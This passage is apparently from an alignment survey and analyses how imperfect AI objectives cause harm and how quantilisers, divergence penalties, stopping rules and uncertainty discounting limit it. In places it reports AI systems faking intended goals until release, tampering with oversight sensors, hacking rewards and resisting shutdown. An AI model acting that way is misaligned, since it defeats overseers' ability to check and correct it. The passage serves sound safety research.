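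The one exception is that training might produce a system that has quite different goals, understands its situation, and pretends to have the intended goals until people release it. Its real values could be almost anything. Grace's argument about distance assumes that developers avoid creating such a system.

Even an AI with the wrong values might do limited harm if it cared only about the near future. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game does not spend the time earning money to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may have little reason to train AI systems that do.

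Grace also doubts that useful systems have to maximise anything. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of simple rules, without looking for a strange new way to make it tidier. If maximisers tend to do things customers hate, customers have a reason to prefer systems that maximise less. Grace notes that this reason is weaker when the side effects harm someone else.

### Rare errors and small errors

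Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept part of this in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. If the error is small in every situation, the 2ε bound from the delivery rounds keeps the harm small too. But they expect the objective to be almost perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong in some others.

Their example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. If people train the AI by rating what the sensors show, they will give the same rating whether things are fine or only look fine, so more examples of this kind would not help. The objective could be right in every ordinary situation and still have an enormous ε.

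Jenner and Treutlein think the comparison with faces fails for a similar reason. A program that generates faces imitates existing ones, but there are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate. The obvious way to get such performance is to search for whatever scores highest. Searching for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like doesn't produce a face. Grace's comparison suits an AI that does what people would do, only faster or more cheaply, while theirs suits an AI that searches far beyond anything people have done.

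They are not reassured by short-term goals either, because an AI that could take over the world within a year might do so to achieve something within the next few years. They add that people have goals that span a century and would want help with them.

Jenner and Treutlein think the safety of systems that follow simple rules depends on the difficulty of the task. Driving a car from one place to another is easy enough to do safely. But if nobody can yet achieve some objective, a system that achieves it reliably must have found a new way, and they expect most new ways to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. This is too sweeping, because a new proof can settle a question that no mathematician could answer without taking anything from anyone. The argument is stronger for tasks that depend on what other people do. Winning an election becomes harder once the other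 side also has an AI that places its advertisements, so both parties have a reason to use ever more capable systems. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that their view of where the danger begins rests more on intuition than on quantitative argument.

### When an AI should maximise its best guess

An AI could also take into account that its objective may be wrong, but Armstrong has shown that this does not always make it more cautious. For example, suppose a robot is in the middle of a row of three squares and can move one square or stay put each turn. Its owner wants it in either the left square or the right one, and each turn in the correct square is worth 1 point. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left square being correct and 49.9% to the right.

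The robot should go left and stay there, although its owner is almost as likely to want it on the right. Its expected score over 100 turns is then 50.1 points. If it instead spends 50 turns on the left, one crossing the middle and 49 on the right, its expected score is 49.5. Armstrong observes that even an owner who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to this rule before knowing which side was more probable.

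The answer changes if each further turn in the same square is worth less than the one before. If *n* turns in the correct square are worth √n points in total, staying on the left is worth about 5 points on average, and splitting the time between the squares is worth about 7. Armstrong shows that the best plan still visits both squares repeatedly when the reduction is much milder than this and later turns count slightly less than earlier ones.

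Armstrong concludes that part of the fear of imperfect objectives comes from a belief that human values have diminishing returns. People do not think that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be as good as one with both. An AI that simply added the values together would miss this and pursue whichever value it could increase most easily.

Maximising a best guess is safe only if the AI also gives the true objective a reasonable probability. Learning methods often favour simple explanations, and human values are probably complicated, so the AI might give the true objective a very low probability or not consider it at all. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve.

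An AI that is uncertain about its objective can also go wrong if the true objective is harder to increase than the other candidates. Suppose its owner might want either people to have flourishing lives or a counter labelled "flourishing lives" to go up. Raising the counter is far easier, so the AI may put nearly all its effort into that. Armstrong proposes rescaling the possible objectives so that the AI can't favour one just because its value can become enormous, though no method of rescaling is perfect.

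Much also depends on whether the possible objectives conflict. If the robot could reach a square worth 0.7 points a turn under one objective and 0.5 under the other, its expected score there would be about 0.6 points a turn, and it would choose that square over the left one. Neither kind of owner would do badly. But if a square were worth 1.5 points under the likelier objective and −0.1 under the other, the expected score would be about 0.7, and the robot would go there too, leaving an owner with the less likely objective worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

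In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks what an AI should do if it knows only that its proxy differs from the true objective. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel out and the AI should maximise the proxy. Armstrong's example is a factory whose owner wants nails, while the proxy counts straight pieces of metal. Say an ordinary factory makes 100 pieces, all good nails, and a powerful AI makes 1,000 pieces, none of them nails. An owner who wants nails would value these outputs at 100 and 0. If the proxy's error were the opposite one, the owner would want twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and would value them at 100 and 2,000. The averages are 100 and 1,000, so if both owners were equally likely, the AI would be right to make plain pieces.

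Nobody wants the second thing, so nobody thinks the two are equally likely. People who fear the factory therefore know something about human wishes that the AI does not. Armstrong suggests at least telling the AI that maximising the proxy would leave people worse off than some default plan, which would stop it from maximising the proxy blindly. A reply to the post points out that the AI could still find a quite different plan with almost as high a proxy score, which the warning would not cover.

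### One wrong state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how accurate an AI's values would have to be to rule out disaster. The model has a set of possible states of the world, a function *f* that gives each state's value to people, and a function *g* that gives its value to the AI. An *optimiser* starts with some probability for every state and shifts the probabilities as its power, *k*, increases. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As *k* increases, the expected value of *g* never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states where *g* is close to its highest value.

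Cross and colleagues call *g* *η-catastrophic* if the expected value of *f* is at most η in the limit, for all starting probabilities and all optimisers. If η is the lowest value *f* can take, they call *g* catastrophic. This definition is demanding because it excludes any *g* that leads to disaster with some optimisers but not others.

In the simplest version, the number of states is finite, values run from 0 to 1, and developers can guarantee that *f* and *g* differ on no more than a given share of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, meaning none has a value of 1 in *f*, a catastrophic *g* can pass this check if the guarantee allows even one wrong state. The proof uses a *g* that gives a value of 1 to the state people like least and matches *f* everywhere else. The AI then prefers that state to all others.

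Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| State | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One optimiser that fits the definition reweights the states by e^(kg), as in Gans's example. If the four states start out equally likely, the chance of a collision is 25% and the average value to people is 0.5. At k = 10, the chance of a collision is 70% and the average value is 0.26. At k = 50, the chance of a collision is 99%.

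The example also distinguishes the two kinds of error in the dispute between Grace and her critics. If *g* gave the collision 0.8, it would still be badly wrong, but a powerful optimiser would send both trains straight on. If every error in *g* were smaller than 0.45, the collision could never score highest. Limiting the size of every error therefore protects people in a way that limiting the number of errors does not.

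Limiting the number of errors also becomes impractical as the system grows. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and developers would have to be certain about every one. The requirement is less strict if people regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic *g* must then assign wrong values to all of those as well. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect and people give the states at least three different values, a catastrophic *g* must have at least 51 errors.

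The result is stronger for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose developers can guarantee that *f* and *g* rarely differ by more than a small tolerance at randomly drawn states. Some catastrophic *g* will still meet that guarantee, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. The main idea of the proof is to construct *g* by copying *f* and adding a thin spike at its lowest point. If the spike covered a millionth of the states, a test of 10,000 random states would miss it 99% of the time.

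The proof puts no limit on how sharply an AI's values can rise between neighbouring states. With such a limit, the spike would need some width, and a strict enough test could exclude it. But the test might have to be extremely strict, because the real world varies in so many ways. In a world with ten dimensions, a spike that covered a tenth of the range in each would take up only one ten-billionth of the whole.

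### Existence and likelihood

These theorems prove that at least one of the functions that pass a check is catastrophic, but not that training would produce it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the function with the spike as not particularly natural, and expect that with a strong check the most natural proxies will be well aligned with people. To estimate the probability of disaster, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible function. They suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the results would depend heavily on the measure of simplicity.

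One random mistake in training gives a rough idea of what lies between the two claims. If the AI learns to rate one of the million switch settings too low, or slightly too high, this will hardly matter. If it learns to rate one setting above all the others, it will choose that setting, and the result will be about as good as a setting picked at random. The harm therefore depends on how bad a typical state is. For the two trains, a random setting is worth 0.5 on average, which is poor but not the worst possible. Yudkowsky would answer that almost all possible arrangements of the world are worthless to people, so a random one would be a disaster.

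Deception would make mistakes less random. A system that pretends to share its developers' values has, in effect, an objective that looks right wherever they check but is wrong elsewhere. If training tends to produce such systems, the catastrophic functions in the theorems matter in practice.

Cross and colleagues also examine an AI that values everything people value but with different weights. Suppose people value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b, where *a* and *b* are the amounts of two goods that compete for resources. If the limit is a² + b² ≤ 100, the best state is worth 22.4 to people and the AI's choice is worth 17.9, a loss of a fifth. If the limit is a + b ≤ 10, the AI puts everything into *b*, and people get 10 instead of 20. With this kind of error, the AI never wastes resources, because it always ends at a point where having more of one good means giving up some of the other.

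Some of those points can still be very bad. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Both are measured accurately, but under some weightings the AI would buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. This supports Grace's view that the size of the error matters. The same kind of mistake can lose a fifth of the value or nearly all of it, depending on how wrong the weights are and how the two goods trade off against each other.

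### Getting what people measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a disaster that could happen gradually, without an AI seizing control. Someone can try many messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes it possible to try a huge number of strategies, so it increases people's power to reach measurable goals faster than their power to reach goals that are hard to measure.

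At first, this improves things. Companies serve customers better and earn more, and the police reduce the number of complaints. But later the easiest way to raise profits may be to manipulate customers and win over regulators, and the easiest way to reduce complaints may be to suppress them and hide failures. Wahi's defect-finding system, tuned to score well with an AI judge, is a small-scale example.

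For a while, people notice these problems and fix the measures. Christiano expects this to become harder as society grows more complicated, until people need AI to fix the measures as well. That AI would also learn by trial and error, so it would need its own measurable goal, such as public confidence in the fixes. Eventually, the many systems pursuing the old measures would oppose any large reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

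There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for some time, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether life was improving. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a sudden version, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

The slow version needs weaker assumptions than Yudkowsky's argument. It doesn't require any single AI to be able to take over the world or to hide its goals. It does assume that the ability to exploit a measure grows faster than the ability to repair it. AI could also help with repairs, for instance by checking claims or writing honest product reviews, and it isn't clear which ability would grow faster.

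### Where the two sides part

Evidence from existing systems does not clearly favour either side on what kind of error to expect. Gao and colleagues measured the over-optimisation that Jenner and Treutlein would expect, but the decline was gradual, and Kwa and colleagues found little sign of enormous errors. Pan and colleagues saw sudden drops, but with proxies designed to be flawed. None of these systems could do what worries Jenner and Treutlein most, which is to tamper with how people judge the results.

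Developers partly control how hard their systems optimise. If a mild optimiser is nearly as useful as a strong one, Grace's point about customers is somewhat persuasive. But if each increase in optimisation helps win an election or a war, people may keep increasing it even when they know the risk.

Jenner and Treutlein think much depends on whether people can keep finding and fixing faults until AI systems are good enough to take over the work of making AI safe. If people can, they can find and fix an imperfect objective like any other fault. If they can't see a fault, or can't fix the first one they see, small errors they left in place earlier could matter enormously.

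The sides may also differ over which loss to count. Suppose the present state of the world is worth 1, the best possible future a million, and extinction 0. A future in which AI systems run everything and people live somewhat better than today might be worth 2. The actual proxy loss would then be −1, an improvement, while the ideal proxy loss would be 999,998, almost the same as for extinction. Someone who thinks mainly about what humanity could achieve would call both outcomes catastrophes, but someone who thinks mainly about the people now alive would see them as very different.

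## How can an imperfect objective be used and still improve on human performance?

People who cannot write down everything they want can still ask for an outcome that is reliably better than what they achieve now. They accept some ideal proxy loss and try to keep the actual proxy loss negative. The 2ε condition from the delivery rounds would guarantee this, but only if they knew the proxy's largest error on any possible option. Several other methods rely on things that are easier to check, such as how well the proxy works when people behave normally, but they all limit how much an algorithm can outperform people.

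### Staying close to human behaviour

In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as cars drove normally. It failed when agents left one car waiting on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this observation to define a proxy relative to a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving. A measure counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across situations and actions, weighted by how often the base policy leads to them. The proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount on things the base policy never does.

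Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is human behaviour, reward hacking is the same as a positive actual proxy loss.

They prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves on the base policy:

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

*P* is the gain on the proxy and *T* is the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far behaviour has moved:

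D = sum of (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency

The sum covers every combination of situation and action. If a policy drops half of what people do and does the other half twice as often, *D* is 1. If the policy does something people never do, *D* is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

The proof splits the proxy into *r* times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has variance 1 − r². A behaviour change of size *D* can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √D. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

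With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the remainder can account for up to 0.6 standard deviations of the proxy gain. A proxy gain of 0.9 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee an improvement, since true reward could have fallen by up to 0.125. If the correlation were only 0.5, the proxy gain would have to exceed 0.87 to guarantee an improvement.

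Gans applies the formula to an example with three possible answers. The proxy's correlation with quality was 0.88, and the original model gave C, the worst answer, only 2% of the time. Always giving A, the best answer, has a divergence of 1.04 from the original model and raises the proxy by 0.97 standard deviations, which guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83. The actual average is 0.9, up from 0.743. Always giving C raises the proxy more, by 1.25 standard deviations, but its divergence is 49, so the formula no longer gives a guarantee.

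The formula depends on an accurate estimate of *r*, which someone has to make by judging the true value of ordinary behaviour. A developer who checked 50 of the original model's answers would have a 36% chance of seeing no C. The proxy would then seem to correlate perfectly with quality, the penalty would be zero, and the formula would wrongly indicate that the model should switch to C.

### How well the penalty works

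Based on the formula, developers could train a system to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √D. Developers of language models already use a penalty based on the KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence, D, grows much faster when a policy makes rare behaviour common. Kwa and colleagues described a policy that exploits one enormously overrated answer and has a KL divergence of only 0.00015 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

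The usual KL penalty compares only the actions two policies take in a given situation, whereas *D* also depends on which situations they reach. This difference matters when small changes in action add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

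Laidlaw and colleagues compared these penalties in five settings. Three were the simulations of traffic, Covid and insulin that Pan and colleagues had used. The fourth copied Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a large reward model serving as the true reward. The last was a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees all the tomatoes as watered. The table gives the true reward in each setting. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

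| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on all behaviour | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

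Optimising the proxy without a penalty always did worse than the base policy, while optimising it with a chi-squared penalty always did better. For traffic, where the base policy was a standard model of human driving, the program trained with the penalty achieved 84% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. For Covid, it achieved only 11%.

These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried each one at several strengths and reported the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure true reward could not choose the strength that way, although the formula suggests a value.

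### Improvements that the formula misses

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, yet the formula gives every policy a guarantee of zero or less.

To illustrate the construction with a correlation of 0.5, suppose a third of a driver's rounds go well, a third go badly because the driver chooses poorly, and a third offer no choice.

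| Type of round | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Good choice | 1 | 1 |
| Poor choice | −1 | 0 |
| No choice | 0 | −1 |

A program that always made the good choice would raise the average true reward from 0 to 0.67 and the average proxy from 0 to 0.33. But the proxy gain is only 0.41 standard deviations, and the remainder could account for 0.71. The proxy's error in rounds with no choice makes the formula's result less certain, although that error cannot affect any decision. Without those rounds, the correlation would be perfect.

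Even a positive guarantee is modest. At a correlation of 0.8 it cannot exceed half of √D, so guaranteeing a gain of two standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 16. The size of a standard deviation also depends on how much existing behaviour varies. If all of a company's drivers plan nearly identical rounds, even a large gain in standard deviations may save only a minute or two. The divergence is also infinite for anything the base policy never does, so the method cannot be used to justify a new idea, even a good one.

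### Drawing from the best of what people do

A simpler way to stay near human behaviour is to imitate people but favour their higher-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a *quantiliser* that does this, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. The designer weights possible actions by how likely a person is to choose them, ranks them by the proxy, and has the system pick at random from the top fraction *q* (the top tenth if *q* = 0.1). MIRI presents this as a precise form of satisficing, Simon's term for accepting a good enough answer.

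A quantiliser that draws from the top fraction q of human actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for people. The expected harm from anything the proxy leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times what people cause. That limit is 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the proxy.

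A higher limit on harm can still leave people better off if the proxy score rises by more than the limit does. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) shows that if *k* is the average hidden harm of human actions, the quantiliser's true value is at least its average proxy score minus *k/q*. Suppose human actions have normally distributed proxy scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and do an average of 2 points of hidden harm.

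| Actions drawn from | Average score | Hidden harm at most | True value at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human actions | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Top half | 116 | 4 | 112 |
| Top quarter | 125 | 8 | 117 |
| Top tenth | 135 | 20 | 115 |
| Top hundredth | 153 | 200 | −47 |

The guarantee is best at about the top quarter and useless at the top hundredth. The designer needs to know only the average amount of hidden harm when people act, not what the harm is.

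That average is hard to estimate if the harm comes from rare disasters. An average of two points of harm per action could mean a loss of two points every time, or a loss of 2 million points once in a million actions. A record of 10,000 human actions would probably contain no such disaster, so the designer would set *k* far too low. The limit may also be too weak to be useful. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a day. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the company would have one about every 100 days. A quantiliser drawing from the top hundredth could cause one every day. This is most likely when the dangerous actions are shortcuts, because shortcuts tend to score well.

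The guarantee also weakens when the system acts repeatedly, which MIRI lists as an unsolved problem. If a system draws from the top tenth of actions at each of six steps, a particular six-action sequence can become a million times as likely as it was for people. Drawing once from the top tenth of complete six-step plans would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but the designer would then need a good model of how people plan whole tasks.

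Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. The figures in the table assume that the proxy misses only harm. If it can also miss benefits worth up to 1 point per action, the guarantee for the top tenth falls by another 9 points. The 2 points of harm could then be what remains after benefits partly offset larger harms, and the quantiliser might keep the harms but lose the benefits. If the benefits the proxy might miss have no limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

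### Quantilisers in practice

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with recordings of people doing them. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a strategy the designer did not want.

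Systems that fully optimised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and had low true scores. The quantilisers did better than these systems in every task. In the hopping task, a quantiliser based on the top hundredth of recordings was also much better than plain imitation of the recordings, but in the other two tasks the quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitation.

Part of the reason may be that a quantiliser has less data to learn from. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top tenth contained only 38. The guarantee applies to a quantiliser that knows exactly how likely people are to choose each action, and a system that estimates this from a few dozen examples may do worse.

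*Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing would solve this problem, because quantilising such a model loses the formal guarantee relative to normal human actions and adds little optimisation for the computation it takes. To draw from the top thousandth, a system has to generate about 1,000 candidates for every answer it uses, and a developer might get more from a larger model. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a writer who has made a related proposal says that how to train a quantiliser at all is an open problem.

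The drawbacks of a quantiliser go beyond these, because it can never do anything that people don't do. One that sampled from complete human chess games could play like the best human players, but not much better.

### Protecting against bad estimates

Engineers often use the phrase *safe policy improvement* for methods that replace a human policy only if the new one is very likely to be better, judging by records of what people did and how it turned out. In the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues developed, the designer states the requirements, an algorithm generates a candidate policy, and the candidate must pass a test on independent data. Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed keeping the existing behaviour wherever there are too few records to justify a change.

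Suppose a company compares a program's rounds with its drivers' rounds on 100 days. The program saves 6 minutes a day on average, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. That average could easily be off by 6 minutes or more, so the company can be 95% confident only that the program adds no more than about 4 minutes a day, and it keeps its drivers' rounds. With the same average and standard deviation over 400 days, it could be 95% confident of saving at least 1 minute a day, and it would switch.

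Waiting for enough data delays real improvements, but it protects the company from being misled by chance. It does not protect against a wrong objective. If the program saves time by leaving parcels in the rain and the company measures only time, more data will make the company more confident in the wrong decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) makes the same point about training methods that limit the size of each change to a policy. These methods make training more stable, but an agent can still exploit a flawed objective.

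A particularly cautious method is to imitate only the attempts that succeeded, as developers of language models do when they train a model on its own correct answers. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating the successes exactly never lowers the success rate. Suppose people use two techniques equally often, one that succeeds 20% of the time and another that succeeds 60% of the time. They succeed 40% of the time overall, and three-quarters of their successes come from the better technique. A system that imitates those successes therefore uses the better technique 75% of the time and succeeds 50% of the time.

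The improvement is a quarter of the original rate. Russo shows that for a single decision like this one, the relative improvement always equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old. The developer can therefore calculate the improvement from the change in the system's behaviour, without running new trials. But the method can change the policy too little to be much use. If the two techniques succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%, one hundredth of the possible gain.

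All this assumes that "success" means what people want. Many tasks are scored on a scale, and developers count an attempt as a success if its score passes a threshold. Russo simulates 100 options, each chosen equally often at first. One reliably scores about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, imitating the successes makes the good option about three times as likely to be chosen. With a threshold of 0.99, the good option becomes about a fifth as likely to be chosen as it was at first, because it passes only 1.5% of the time and the erratic ones pass about 7% of the time. The system then does worse than it did before imitation. A demanding definition of success can reward luck even when every score is correct.

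### Changing the proxy, or stopping

Another approach is to use a proxy only while it works and then replace it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described an exact way of doing this, which Neth examines. The designer works out each feature's *sensitivity*, the true value added by giving that feature a little more of the resource. The proxy then includes only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while everything else stays fixed. The algorithm moves resources from the less sensitive feature to the more sensitive one, and the designer repeats the process with a new pair. If the compactness condition holds, the result approaches the best possible state.

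Of these methods, only this one is meant to remove the ideal loss, but Neth points out that it requires the designer to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The algorithm also has to hold all the other features constant, including any that nobody can measure.

A rougher version would be to switch objectives whenever people notice that something is missing. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, a planner who had maximised happiness until it reached 4 and beauty was 2, for a true value of 6, might notice the ugliness and maximise beauty instead. True value would rise to about 6.64, then fall back to 6 when beauty reached 4 and to 4.25 when no happiness was left. To avoid such losses, the planner would have to keep switching in time.

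Using several proxies at once reduces this problem, since an action that exploits one will often score badly on another. Neth accepts that this helps but notes that a feature nobody can measure will be missing from every proxy.

Neth's other suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. Karwowski and colleagues' rule instead stops optimisation before any decline, which requires an estimate of how far the proxy is from the true objective.

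Stopping limits the loss to whatever happens before someone notices the decline, but it does not guarantee an improvement on the human baseline, because true value might fall from the start. Suppose a company asks people to give 100 of its system's answers a score out of 100 every week, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20. Two weekly averages will often differ by 3 points by chance. If quality is falling by 1 point a week, the decline will take about six weeks to stand out clearly.

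Neth lists further difficulties. Harm may take years to appear. True value may fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's actions while the system is helping, so stopping the system would make things worse. An institution may have legal or other reasons to carry on. With AI, the method also works only if the system lets people switch it off. Some evidence suggests that current language models resist being switched off, though it isn't clear how much of this resistance is role-play. Neth still thinks making systems easy to switch off is probably more tractable than finding the best proxy for every situation.

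How much performance is lost depends on how early people stop using the system. If they stop at the first bad week, they will often abandon a system that was still improving, but they will lose some of the gain if they wait for proof of a problem.

### Testing with requirements the system has not seen

People can also check for missing features before they use a system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest replacing one large objective with many specific requirements, each with its own measure, kind of situation and threshold for an acceptable result. Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others it has never seen. If it meets those too, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass particular tests.

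Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. One model might predict very accurately where in a wide lane people will drive, but be likely to hit a rare obstacle. Because obstacles are rare, its average score could still be better than a safer model's. With separate requirements, the obstacle test has its own threshold, and accuracy in ordinary driving cannot make up for failing it. Developers can also give obstacles as much weight in the tests as they like, however rare obstacles are on the road.

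Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many tests are enough. Suppose all results are losses between 0 and 1, and the developers want to detect a system that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. They need 120 requirements drawn at random, with 35 fresh examples of each, or 4,200 examples in all. A system that bad has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The number of tests doesn't depend on the system's size or complexity.

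If the developers set each threshold at human level, passing would be good evidence that the system is at least about as good as people on most of the requirements. But the requirements it fails could be the ones that matter most, since the calculation counts failures and doesn't weight them by seriousness. If the developers change the system after seeing the results, they need new requirements for the next test. Most importantly, the result applies only to the collection of requirements from which they drew the tests. For example, if nobody included construction zones, the system could pass every test and still drive into one.

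A system that only just meets a requirement will often fail the test by chance, so it has to beat most thresholds by a clear margin to pass all 120. Developers may therefore reject a system that is better than people. The thresholds also don't reward exceeding a requirement, so a car that has met its comfort target gets no credit for a more comfortable ride, even if passengers would prefer one.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a way to train a system to meet many requirements. After each round of training, the developers give more weight to the requirements that the system still fails. This produces many versions of the system, and the developers pick one at random each time they use it. If a single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and each round of training succeeds, choosing this way meets all the training requirements on average. An individual version may not,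 so a passenger on a given trip could get one that is bad at avoiding obstacles. The proof covers only the requirements used in training. It is still an open question how many requirements a system must train on before it also meets new ones.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some methods keep the proxy but give it less weight where it seems unreliable. Singha treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability, both among several copies of the system that each estimate how good an action is and among the people who rate it. The more disagreement there is, the less a high reward counts in training.

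A simple rule of this kind would subtract the standard deviation of the estimates from their average. Suppose three estimates for a familiar plan are 9.5, 10 and 10.5, and three for an unusual plan are 4, 18 and 20. The unusual plan has the higher average, 14 against 10. After the subtraction, the unusual plan scores 5.3 and the familiar plan scores 9.5, so the system chooses the familiar plan.

Singha reports that the method produced up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking than other methods in small grid worlds and performed well on simulated walking robots. It also caused hardly any safety violations when Singha added noise to the ratings. But the raters were simulated, so the experiments do not show whether disagreement among real people reveals the errors that matter.

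The method assumes, as Singha states, that the proxy's errors are small wherever the estimates and the raters agree. This assumption can easily fail. If every rater prefers answers that sound confident, they will agree on confident answers that are wrong, and every copy of the system will learn the same preference. If a city rates traffic programs only by average speed, disagreement won't reveal that a program leaves a car stuck on the slip road.

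Discounting makes the system less likely to choose anything unfamiliar, including good ideas. If the unusual plan in the example was really worth 18, the system has given up 8 points to avoid the risk that it was worth 4. Trying the unusual plan on a small scale and measuring the result could recover some of that loss, as long as the measurement includes what people care about and a bad outcome can be undone.
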